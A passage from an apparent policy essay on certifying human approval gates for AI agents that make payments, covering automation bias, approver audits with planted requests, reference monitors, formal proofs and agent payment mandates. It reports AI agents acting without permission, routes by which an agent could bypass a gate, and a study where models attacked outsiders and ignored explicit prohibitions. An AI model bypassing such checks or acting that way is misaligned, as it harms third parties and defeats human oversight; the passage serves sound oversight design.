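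Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments to doctors. In a separate fact sheet, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. Cigna adds that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also describes PxDx as simple sorting that uses no algorithms or AI. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate, without giving another, and argues that its doctors could work efficiently by relying on evidence-based coverage policies.

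Cigna's last point is somewhat persuasive. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill gives a different one, a doctor may need only a moment to confirm the mismatch. But then the policy's list of diagnoses determines the outcome, and the doctor only signs off on it. An insurer could defend that as a sensible way to handle cheap tests, but it would be hard to call it a doctor's judgement about a patient.

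Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging, among other things, that it had broken a promise in its plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. It let some of the patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members of its plans and had violated California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News notes that a ruling of this kind doesn't decide who is right.

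Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the surviving claims because they had no evidence that PxDx had handled their bills. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but couldn't prove it. A supplier harmed by a purchasing agent would have the same problem if only the manufacturer knew how its approvers had reviewed a payment.

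Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by January 2027 and the plaintiffs reply by March. No court has yet ruled on whether 1.2 seconds, if that figure is correct, is enough time for a medical decision.

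### How often people miss the machine's mistakes

People also miss many problems even when they have the time and information to check properly. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it missed the problem about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

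Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in *Radiology* in 2023 in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

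Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the figures closest to those for a permission gate. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user before running many commands. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands out of habit. The two rates don't prove this, because most commands are harmless, and a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the program written differently. So Anthropic also ran an experiment, in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

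The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

Testers may also have cared less than they would about their own work, since nothing valuable could break in the test environment. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it used these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

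Its usage data also show that about 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. A purchasing approver who sees thirty consequential requests a day, rather than a stream of trivial ones, may well do much better than 13.6 per cent, but a certifier should test her before assuming so.

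### What improves checking

Holding people responsible for accuracy seems to help. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Scoring people only on how many cases they clear creates the opposite incentive.

Making people think before they see the answer also helps. In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI recommendations and explanations with designs that forced people to think, for example by having them decide before seeing the recommendation. People relied less on wrong recommendations when the design forced them to think, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that lets its approvers choose the most convenient screen may therefore end up with the least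 effective one. For a purchase, the approver could enter the account number from the invoice before the screen shows the agent's version.

Training has had mixed results. In another flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues told some of the students about automation bias and the errors it causes. These students followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they were no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to report. So training might help an approver reject a bad payment but not notice that an expected request never arrived.

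In the same experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as individuals, which weakens the case for the two-person rule in Article 14. People working side by side can each assume that the other is checking. The AI Act requires both people to verify the match separately, which may avoid this problem, but both could still make the same mistake.

Suppose each of two approvers catches 80 per cent of bad requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 per cent would get past both. But suppose half of each approver's misses involve invoices forged well enough to fool anyone, which make up 10 per cent of bad requests. Then about 11 per cent would get past both, nearly three times as many. The second approval could catch more if the second person checked something else, for instance by phoning the supplier while the first compares the documents.

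Most of these experiments used simulated tasks, and several used students as participants. Their results are a good reason to try a technique, but a deployer still has to measure whether its own approvers improve.

### Whether the approver just takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that the people who supervise automated systems often serve as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the company and its technology, even if they had little control over what happened.

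The death of Elaine Herzberg is the usual example. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator was distracted by her phone. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its operators badly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

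A safe harbour could make this worse, because a record of human approval helps the developer in court. The software firm could design an agent that sends its customers far more requests than anyone can read, then point to the approver's click whenever a payment goes wrong. The manufacturer would bear the loss and might dismiss the approver. In a 2022 paper examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green similarly argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt bad systems and harder to hold anyone responsible for them. He proposed that agencies produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

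One reply is that many overseers do have some control. Uber's operator could have watched the road, and an approver can phone a supplier about a new bank account. Without the approver, the $40,000 would go out on Friday evening.

That reply is correct, but it doesn't help an approver who gets 400 requests in an afternoon. The standard could do better by treating a click as a human final decision only if the records show that the approver had authority, competence, information and time, and was free to refuse. Otherwise, the action would count as unapproved, and the developer could not use the click in its defence. The European payment rules treat authentication records in much the same way.

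Evidence from tests would also make it harder to blame one person. If a manufacturer knows that its approvers catch only one bad request in seven and keeps using them, it can hardly claim that the latest loss was one employee's fault. It could still sack the employee, but the standard could at least make approvers responsible for steps within their control, such as opening the invoice, and the company responsible for how many bad requests get through.

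### What an auditor can measure

The gate's records should let an auditor calculate how long each approver took over each request, because an average can hide very fast approvals. An approver who averages two minutes across 600 requests could have approved 500 of them in three seconds each and spent nearly 12 minutes on each of the other 100. The auditor should look for clusters of very short times, and for large batches of approvals with almost the same timestamp.

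The auditor can decide what approval time is too short by timing several competent people as they carefully check typical requests. If none of them can compare an invoice with a supplier record in less than 20 seconds, a three-second approval is strong evidence that nobody made the comparison. A long approval time is only weak evidence of a check, because the approver may have left the request open while doing something else.

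Heavy workloads explain many short decision times. The monthly total matters less than the busiest periods, because 30 requests a day can become 200 on the last day of the month. At two minutes each, those 200 would take six hours and 40 minutes. If refusals disappear on such days, neither the average decision time nor the monthly refusal rate would reveal this to an auditor.

A low refusal rate doesn't by itself show whether an approver is reviewing requests properly, although the refusal rate is the figure managers are most likely to ask for. If 1 per cent of the 600 monthly requests are bad, a perfect approver refuses six and approves 99 per cent, while an approver who never reads anything approves 100 per cent. Somebody who refuses 3 per cent at random, perhaps because her manager expects to see some refusals, looks more diligent than either, but her 18 refusals a month include a bad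 request only about once in five or six months.

Even a month without a single refusal is hard to interpret. If 1 per cent of requests are bad and the approver catches 80 per cent of those, she would have such a month less than 1 per cent of the time, so the auditor should be suspicious. But if a better agent makes only one bad request in a thousand, she would have one about 62 per cent of the time. The auditor usually doesn't know how many requests were bad, because uncaught bad requests look just like good ones.

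The SCHUFA court's reasoning is also hard to use as a general test, because a lender who almost always follows a score may be deferring to it, or may be checking carefully and finding it almost always right.

Refusals are more useful for judging whether approvers are free to say no. The auditor can sample refusals and check what happened after each one. If a manager overruled most of them, or the agent kept resubmitting the request until somebody else approved it, approvers have little real power to refuse. Interviews can reveal whether refusing has consequences that don't appear in the records.

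### A test with fifty planted requests

Sending approvers bad requests is the most direct way to find out whether they notice them. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. For the purchasing agent, the auditor might prepare a payment to an account whose number differs from the supplier's by two digits, an invoice that the company has already paid, and a change of bank details requested from an unfamiliar email address. The test requests have to arrive through the normal queue and look like the others, and the gate must be unable to carry them out even if the approver says yes.

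Suppose an approver catches 40 of 50 planted requests. Her measured detection rate is 80 per cent, but her true rate could be higher or lower. A 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual statistical range for this uncertainty, runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. If she had caught eight of only ten planted requests, the interval would run from about 49 to 94 per cent, which is too wide to be much use.

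If 1 per cent of her 600 real requests are bad, six arrive each month. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, she stops 4.8 of them and about 1.2 pass, or roughly 14 a year. The ends of the interval give a range of 0.7 to 2 passing each month. If she did only as well as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, about 5.2 of the six would pass.

A standard that requires a detection rate of "at least 80 per cent" should specify whether that means the measured rate or the true rate. An approver who catches 40 out of 50 has a measured rate of exactly 80 per cent, but she would have to catch at least 45 for the auditor to be 95 per cent confident that her true rate is above 80 per cent.

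The same 40 out of 50 can also hide a serious problem. If five approvers received ten planted requests each, four of them might have caught all ten while the fifth approved everything. Or one approver might have caught all 30 wrong amounts but only 10 of the 20 false bank details, which are more expensive to miss. The auditor should report results by person and by type of request, which requires more tests than a single overall figure does.

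The test must also count wrongly refused requests, because an approver who refuses everything will catch all 50 bad ones. If the approver refuses 5 per cent of the 594 good requests, the company has about 30 needless delays a month. The company may accept these delays, but it should know about them before it treats the detection rate as a success.

A harder problem is that planting bad requests makes them more common, and people are better at finding things they see often. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If the auditor plants all 50 requests in one month, the share of bad requests rises from 1 per cent to nearly 9 per cent, so the approver is likely to do better that month than in an ordinary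 one.

Spreading the 50 planted requests over a year adds about four a month and raises the share of bad requests to only about 1.7 per cent. The result is more realistic but takes a year to obtain. For a first certificate, the auditor could test several approvers over two or three months, treat the result as optimistic, and then continue testing at a lower rate. Approvers should know that the company plants requests, but not when. If knowing this makes them more careful all year, that is a further benefit of the test.

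Planted requests may be easier to spot than real fraud, because fraudsters have more time and a stronger motive to deceive than the people who write the tests. The auditor should therefore base some planted requests on frauds that companies have suffered, and replace the requests regularly so that approvers don't learn to recognise them. The developer shouldn't write them, because it would benefit from easy ones.

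## Building permission into the system so that it can be checked

Testing approvers achieves little if the agent can pay without asking them. The certifier must also verify that no consequential action goes ahead until an authorised person approves it. How hard this is depends on whether the developer puts the rule in the model's instructions or in separate software between the model and the bank.

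### Why an instruction is hard to certify

The easiest approach is to add a sentence to the model's instructions, such as "get approval before paying more than $5,000". The model receives this sentence as text, along with supplier emails, invoices and error messages, and all of these affect its output. A certifier has to run the model on many tasks and count how often it fails to ask, because inspecting the model won't reveal the rule.

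The purchasing agent takes about 7,200 consequential actions a year. If it asks permission for 99.9 per cent of them, about seven a year would go ahead without approval. That estimate would apply only to the model version and the kinds of task that the certifier tested.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small language models in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Under their written policy, the models had to get the customer's confirmation before making certain changes. In the runs with a gate, it stopped 338 attempts to make such a change without confirmation. The leading commercial models are far larger and presumably do better, but Claude Haiku 4.5's form submissions, described earlier, show that commercial models can also fail in this way.

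Many commercial agents have a second language model review proposed commands, according to *Tether* (2026). This may catch mistakes, but the certifier then has to sample two models instead of one. Instructing the agent to ask first is still useful, because an agent that asks early wastes less time than one that the gate repeatedly blocks.

### The reference monitor

A permission gate is a kind of reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described this idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The monitor had to check every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what the program's user was allowed to do. It also had to be tamper-proof and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

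Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show the weakness of an ordinary design. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write a file, the operating system did the work for it, mostly with the memory check switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including supporting software, it was much too large to check. Every known team of test attackers had broken into the systems of the day. Anderson argued that even a failed attack would not prove a system secure, since the team might have missed a flaw.

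The idea of a permission rule is nearly as old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a "prescript" in its glossary as a rule that somebody must follow before getting access. Such a rule introduces "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

Controlling credentials is the main way to make sure that every payment by the purchasing agent goes through the gate. If only the gate holds the company's bank login, a payment by any other route fails at the bank. But a banking session saved in the agent's web browser could let it pay without going through the gate. The certifier should list every credential that can move money or change supplier records and confirm that the agent can't reach any of them.

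To be protected from tampering, the gate has to run where the agent can't change anything, including the code, the payment limits, the list of approvers and the record of used approvals.

The gate can also be small. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The software that applies the rules and supplies their data adds to that, but the total is still tiny compared with a language model.

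Developers disagree about where to put the gate. A gate that receives structured tool calls can read the payee and amount directly, but it can check only the actions that the agent declares. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so it works whichever tool the agent uses, but it has to interpret the traffic. *Tether* addresses a similar problem for agents that run commands in a terminal, by inferring actions such as reading, copying or uploading from programs' requests to the operating system. Structured calls are enough for a purchasing agent because it needs few tools, provided it has no other way to reach the outside world.

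### One payment from request to record

Take the $40,000 payment on Friday evening again, and suppose that this time the supplier really has changed banks.

At seven o'clock the agent issues a call to pay $40,000 into the new account. The gate intercepts the call and treats everything in it as unverified. The agent may add a note saying that the finance director has already agreed, but the note has no effect because the gate accepts approvals only from its own approval system.

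The gate then classifies the payment. The amount is above $5,000, and the account isn't on the list of accounts that a person has approved, so the payment needs permission on both grounds. The gate would also hold the payment if the supplier database were down or the call didn't specify a currency, since missing information should never count as permission.

Next, the gate stores an exact copy of the request and adds it to the approver's queue. When she opens it on Monday, ordinary software builds the screen from that copy. She sees the payee, account number and amount exactly as the gate will send them, next to the invoice and the supplier's previous account. If the agent has written a summary, such as "routine payment to our packaging supplier", the screen should show it separately and label it as the agent's. A bad summary could still mislead her about the reason for the payment, but she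 would see where the money would go.

She phones the supplier on the old number and confirms the change. She then approves the payment with a security key, a small device that holds her private signing code. The device signs a hash of the request, a short string computed from its full contents. The hash changes if anyone alters even one digit of the request. Nobody can produce this signature without her device, so it is better evidence of her approval than a click from an account with a shared password.

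The gate now issues an approval with its own serial number. The approval is valid until Tuesday evening for one payment of $40,000 to that account for that invoice. European payment law similarly ties a customer's approval to one amount and payee.

Before paying, the gate recomputes the hash from the order it is about to send. It checks the signature, the approver's authority, the expiry time and the list of used approvals. It marks the approval as used and then sends the order to the bank. If it sent the order first and crashed before marking the approval, it might pay twice when it restarted. Sankar and colleagues also record the call before the tool runs, and *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses up the approval even if the tool then fails. The disadvantage is that the approver will occasionally have to approve a payment again because the first attempt never went out.

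The gate records the approval and the payment as separate entries with the same serial number, so an auditor can search for payments that have no matching approval. It also records refusals.

### The property to verify

The gate should guarantee that a matching, unexpired and unused approval from an authorised person precedes every consequential action. In logical notation:

∀a [ C(a) ∧ H(a) → ∃p ( M(p,a) ∧ A(p,a) ∧ i(p) < t(a) ≤ e(p) ∧ U(p,a) ∧ ∀b ( U(p,b) → b = a ) ) ]

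The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The letters have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| C(a), H(a) | Action a is consequential, and it happens | The $40,000 payment goes out |
| M(p,a) | Approval p matches action a | Same account, amount and invoice |
| A(p,a) | The person who signed p had authority to approve a | She may approve payments of this size |
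| i(p), e(p), t(a) | When p was issued, when it expires, and when a happens | Monday morning, Tuesday evening, and a time in between |
| U(p,a) | Action a uses up approval p | The payment has the approval's serial number |

The last part of the formula requires any action b that uses approval p to be the same action as a, so one approval can't release two payments. Without M, an approval for $400 could release a $40,000 payment.

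A gate that blocked every payment would satisfy the formula, so a standard must also require that properly approved payments go through. Shivakumar and colleagues likewise check for useful results separately from safety.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has such a property. For a gate, the proof can check each kind of step the program takes. Issuing an approval adds a new one to the list. Releasing a payment moves a matching approval to the used list, and no step removes it from there. If the property holds at the start and none of these steps can break it, it holds after any number of them. Shivakumar and colleagues prove a very similar theorem about exact matching and single use, although their approvals last for one task instead of expiring at a set time.

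A proof of this kind covers every possible sequence of calls, whereas testing would take thousands of years to demonstrate the lowest failure rates that safety engineers require of machinery. Sankar and colleagues also prove that their gate applies its rules as written, including rules about the past. Their language has the operators "once", for something that happened earlier, and "since", for something that has remained true from that point on. A developer could use them to require that somebody approved the request and that nobody has withdrawn the approval since.

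### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers only the payments that the gate releases, but H(a) covers every payment. These are the same payments only if there is no other route to the bank, which the certifier has to establish by examining the credentials and the network. Sankar and colleagues state this condition explicitly. Their guarantee also depends on the gate receiving accurate data about the outside world.

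Similarly, the gate can act only on its own classification of an action, while C(a) refers to whether the action really is consequential. Suppose a developer registers a tool called "update supplier" as changing delivery preferences, but the tool can also replace bank details. The gate would let a change of bank details through without violating any of its rules. Shivakumar and colleagues demonstrate the same fault with a tool that deletes several items at once. When the tool's registration omitted some of its effects, their monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

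The customer service experiment shows roughly how much a gate's rules can miss. Without the gate, the models carried out at least 33 actions that its rules prohibited, and with the gate they carried out none. But a language model acting as judge found violations of the full written policy in about 6 per cent of sessions with the gate, compared with 9.7 per cent without it. The judge makes mistakes, so some of these violations may not be real. Others presumably involved parts of the policy that nobody had turned into rules.

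Several research systems try to improve classification by tracking where information came from. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes one called CaMeL, which makes a plan from the user's trusted request and then tracks each value through a restricted program. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test. A purchasing gate could use the same method to require approval for any account number that came from an email instead of the supplier database. *ConfGuard* itself checks whether the values an agent proposes for an industrial machine are physically plausible. A purchasing gate could likewise check an invoice against the quantity the warehouse received.

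Details can also change after approval. If the approval identifies the payee only as "supplier 118", and somebody edits that supplier's bank details before the payment goes out, the approval is still valid and the money goes to the new account. The approval should therefore include the account number. Sankar and colleagues go further and tie each confirmation to a particular version of the underlying records, so that a relevant change to them requires a new confirmation.

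Proofs also usually cover only part of the software. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, a separate Python program translates the policy and calls the tools, and the proof assumes it does both correctly. A certifier should get a list of such assumptions from the developer and check each one by other means.

No proof can establish that an approval was wise. A(p,a) covers only the approver's authority, so the other conditions for a human final decision have to be checked with the tests and records described earlier.

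### Signed mandates for agent payments

The payments industry is already developing signed approvals for agents. The best-documented scheme is AP2, a protocol for purchases by AI agents. Google created it and then donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

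Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a shop first signs the final contents and price of the order. The agent then prepares two approvals, called mandates, for the customer to sign, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the shop's order. The customer reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not rely on a language model. The shop checks the purchase mandate before completing the sale, and the payment provider checks the payment mandate before giving the agent any means of paying. The shop and the payment provider both return receipts. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the result as a durable record of consent.

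AP2 therefore puts the checks with the companies that hold the goods and the money, where an agent can't easily avoid them. The disadvantage for a certifier is that evidence about one purchase may be spread across four or five companies. The protocol also leaves others to decide how long these companies must keep the mandates and how to retrieve them in a dispute.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that signatures and expiry dates are meant to guarantee that a mandate is authentic, unaltered and still in date. They can't ensure that it is used only once, because the signature is still valid the second time somebody presents it, so someone has to keep a list of used mandates.

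In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three similar protocols in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. Across 86 verification cases, they reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. These concern formal models, so they don't necessarily mean that payments can go wrong in a live system. But a permission standard shouldn't treat compliance with a payment protocol as sufficient proof that the permission property holds.

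### Standing approvals

AP2 also lets customers approve purchases in advance. Google's example is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The customer signs a set of limits, and the agent later signs the actual purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment provider then check that the purchase is within the limits. AP2 recommends that the advance approval expire as soon as the task allows.

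In this mode the purchase goes ahead if nobody responds, so the customer has approved the limits but not the particular purchase. A permission standard could accept such standing approvals for the kinds of payment that it already allows without individual approval. One example is a monthly allowance of, say, $7,500 for a packaging supplier until the end of the year.

The single-use condition then becomes a limit on the running total, including the proposed payment. If the agent has already paid the supplier $7,000 this month and proposes another $1,500, the gate must calculate that the total would be $8,500 and block the call. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the monitor suspends the call, computes the state that would follow, and either discards that state or carries out the action.

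AP2 relies partly on the shopping agent to prevent overuse of an advance mandate. The agent must not present the mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. A permission standard should instead have the gate or the payment provider count each use, so that the certifier doesn't have to examine the agent's behaviour.

Broadening a standing approval can block work that was previously allowed. Suppose the gate holds permission for one payment to supplier B and one to supplier A, and checks them in that order. A manager then extends the B permission to cover either supplier. If the agent pays A first, it uses up the extended permission, and its payment to B fails. The change also lets the agent pay A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues give an equivalent example involving deletions. They wrote 51 policy changes to test an automatic check for changes that make existing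 work impossible. The check passed all 21 changes that kept existing work possible and none of the other 30.

That check doesn't detect new dangers, because a rule change can keep all existing work possible and also allow an extra payment. The certifier should therefore require a separate safety check whenever the deployer edits the rules.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

The purchasing agent might ask a second agent to arrange freight, and the second agent might then try to pay a haulier. The gate must identify which agent is making the request and on whose behalf. If both agents use the same employee's login, the records will show only the employee.

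NIST's February 2026 concept paper on this problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), considers adapting existing standards such as OAuth, which gives a program a token with limited rights so that it doesn't need the user's password, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. It leaves open how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The concept paper initially covers only agents within a company, where the company has more control, so a supplier's agent would be outside its scope. AP2 also leaves delegation between agents for later.

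Even before this work is finished, a standard can set the basic rule that an agent may delegate the ability to propose actions within its own limits, but never the ability to approve them. The freight agent would need its own identity, and its payments would count towards the same running totals. The gate could also link each identity to a certified configuration and refuse requests from an agent that has switched to an uncertified model.

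### Emergencies and absent approvers

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit to illustrate a safe default. People outside can't come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. An emergency rule for an agent should be just as narrow.

Suppose a pipe bursts at two in the morning and a plumber wants an $8,000 deposit. The gate should first contact whoever is on call. If nobody answers, it could use a standing emergency approval that covers listed contractors up to $10,000. A water sensor should trigger this approval, because the agent's claim of an emergency isn't reliable enough. The gate should alert managers immediately and block further emergency payments until one of them renews the approval. It doesn't need a general override for breakdowns, since an employee can still pay through the bank's website with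 her own login.

In all other cases, the gate should refuse if no approver is available, though this can prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks. In a separate experiment, Sankar and colleagues let agents read customer data but gave them no permission to change anything and no way to get confirmation, as if the approver were never available. The success rate of attacks using direct malicious instructions fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. When a simulated customer was available to confirm changes and refusals came with an explanation, task completion fell only from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant.

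A gate can occasionally help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on tool calls can raise the success rate by blocking some actions that would have ruined the task.

Unanswered requests should pass to a deputy or expire. Otherwise, an approver who handles 30 requests a day would return from a week's leave to find 150 of them, many out of date, and be tempted to approve them in bulk.

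The gate also has to notify the agent when it has refused a request or is still holding it. Otherwise, as *Kairos* warns, the agent may continue as if the action had happened, for example by telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The agent can do other work while it waits, and the gate can store proposed changes to internal records separately until a person approves them. The agent could then add a new bank account to its draft on Friday evening, but no one could pay into it until a person approved the change on Monday.

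## Testing a system before certifying it

Once a developer has built a permission gate, the certifier first fixes the exact configuration to test and writes down the claim that the evidence should support. It then inspects the design, tests the gate alone, and tests the whole system with the model running. Finally, it writes the argument that links the evidence to the claim and lists what it didn't test. Writing the claim before testing matters because a certifier that runs the tests first can usually find some claim that the results happen to support.

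### Fixing the configuration and the claim

A system can change a great deal while its model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists instructions, filters, memory, tool access and the routing of requests among several models as parts that can change. Routing is easy to overlook. If the software firm sends some of the purchasing agent's work to a cheaper model at busy times, a certifier who tests when demand is low may never encounter that model.

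Brundage and colleagues also warn against assuming, without checking, that a test copy matches the deployed system. For the gate, the certifier can compare hashes of the code and settings at the test site with those at a customer's site. A model that runs on somebody else's servers is harder to identify. The paper suggests developing statistical signatures that would help an auditor confirm that the audited model is the deployed one.

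The claim needs to include a failure rate and specify which actions the rate is measured over. For the purchasing agent, the claim might be that fewer than 1 in 10,000 consequential actions go ahead without a valid approval. If the firm counted all 20,000 monthly actions instead of the 600 consequential ones, the same number of failures would give a rate 33 times lower.

The certifier inspects the design next, because an afternoon's inspection can reveal problems that thousands of trials would miss. It lists the credentials, reads the gate's code and checks the assumptions behind any formal proof. For example, it might find a setting that lets the firm's support staff switch the gate off, which no test would trigger unless somebody knew to try it.

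### Testing the gate, then the whole system

To test the gate alone, the certifier leaves the model out and sends tool calls from a script. Varied calls reveal more than a thousand repeats of one call, because the gate will normally respond to the same call in the same way each time. The certifier should try payments of exactly $5,000 and one cent more, amounts in yen, two simultaneous uses of one approval, and an approval signed by somebody who has left the company. It should cut the power just after the gate marks an approval as used. It should also confirm that properly approved payments go through.

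To test the whole system, the certifier connects the gate to the model and to a simulated bank. It should count payments in the simulated bank's records, because a payment that bypassed the gate won't appear in the gate's log. It should also count the agent's failed attempts to get around the gate.

Research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates why failed attempts matter. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and measured how often they tried to attack outsiders unconnected to the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage of an attack, and Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent of runs. But when the models stopped, Opus 5's written reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly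 cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse where the obstacles are smaller. Similarly, if the purchasing agent makes no unapproved payments because the simulated bank rejected its logins, the certifier has learned little about whether the agent waits for permission.

A trial that ends early without an attack also shouldn't count as a pass. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that longer runs might have produced more attacks.

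Testers need to watch how a model acts rather than rely on asking it what it would do. In replays based on a real incident, six of seven models frequently continued an attack even though, when asked separately about the same circumstances, they said it would harm real people. An explicit prohibition did not always work either. When the researchers added a section forbidding the attack to the summary of earlier work that Anthropic's Mythos 5 received, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

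### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the certifier runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of an unpermitted action. The probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

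p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a claim that a system fails fewer than 1 in 10,000 times therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The table applies the rule to 1,000 customers who each have 600 consequential actions a month.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate | Unpermitted actions a month within that limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6,000 |
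| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 600 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 60 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 6 |
| 1,800,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit of 1 in 10,000, or even zero, but 30,000 clean trials can't rule out 60 unpermitted actions a month.

If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 47,000 trials. The certifier should decide in advance how many failures to allow. A test that allows no failures in 30,000 trials would reject a very good system, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a test that allows one failure in 47,000.

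A developer can also pass by trying repeatedly. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 actions has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. The standard should therefore require the developer to disclose every earlier attempt, including those with other certifiers. When the developer fixes a fault, the trial count should go back to zero, because the fixed system is a new configuration.

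Writing 30,000 test tasks that differ in ways that matter is much harder than running them. If a simulated purchasing task takes three minutes, 30,000 of them take 1,500 hours, or 15 hours on 100 copies of the system at once, so computing time is rarely the main obstacle.

### Why 30,000 trials may be worth far fewer

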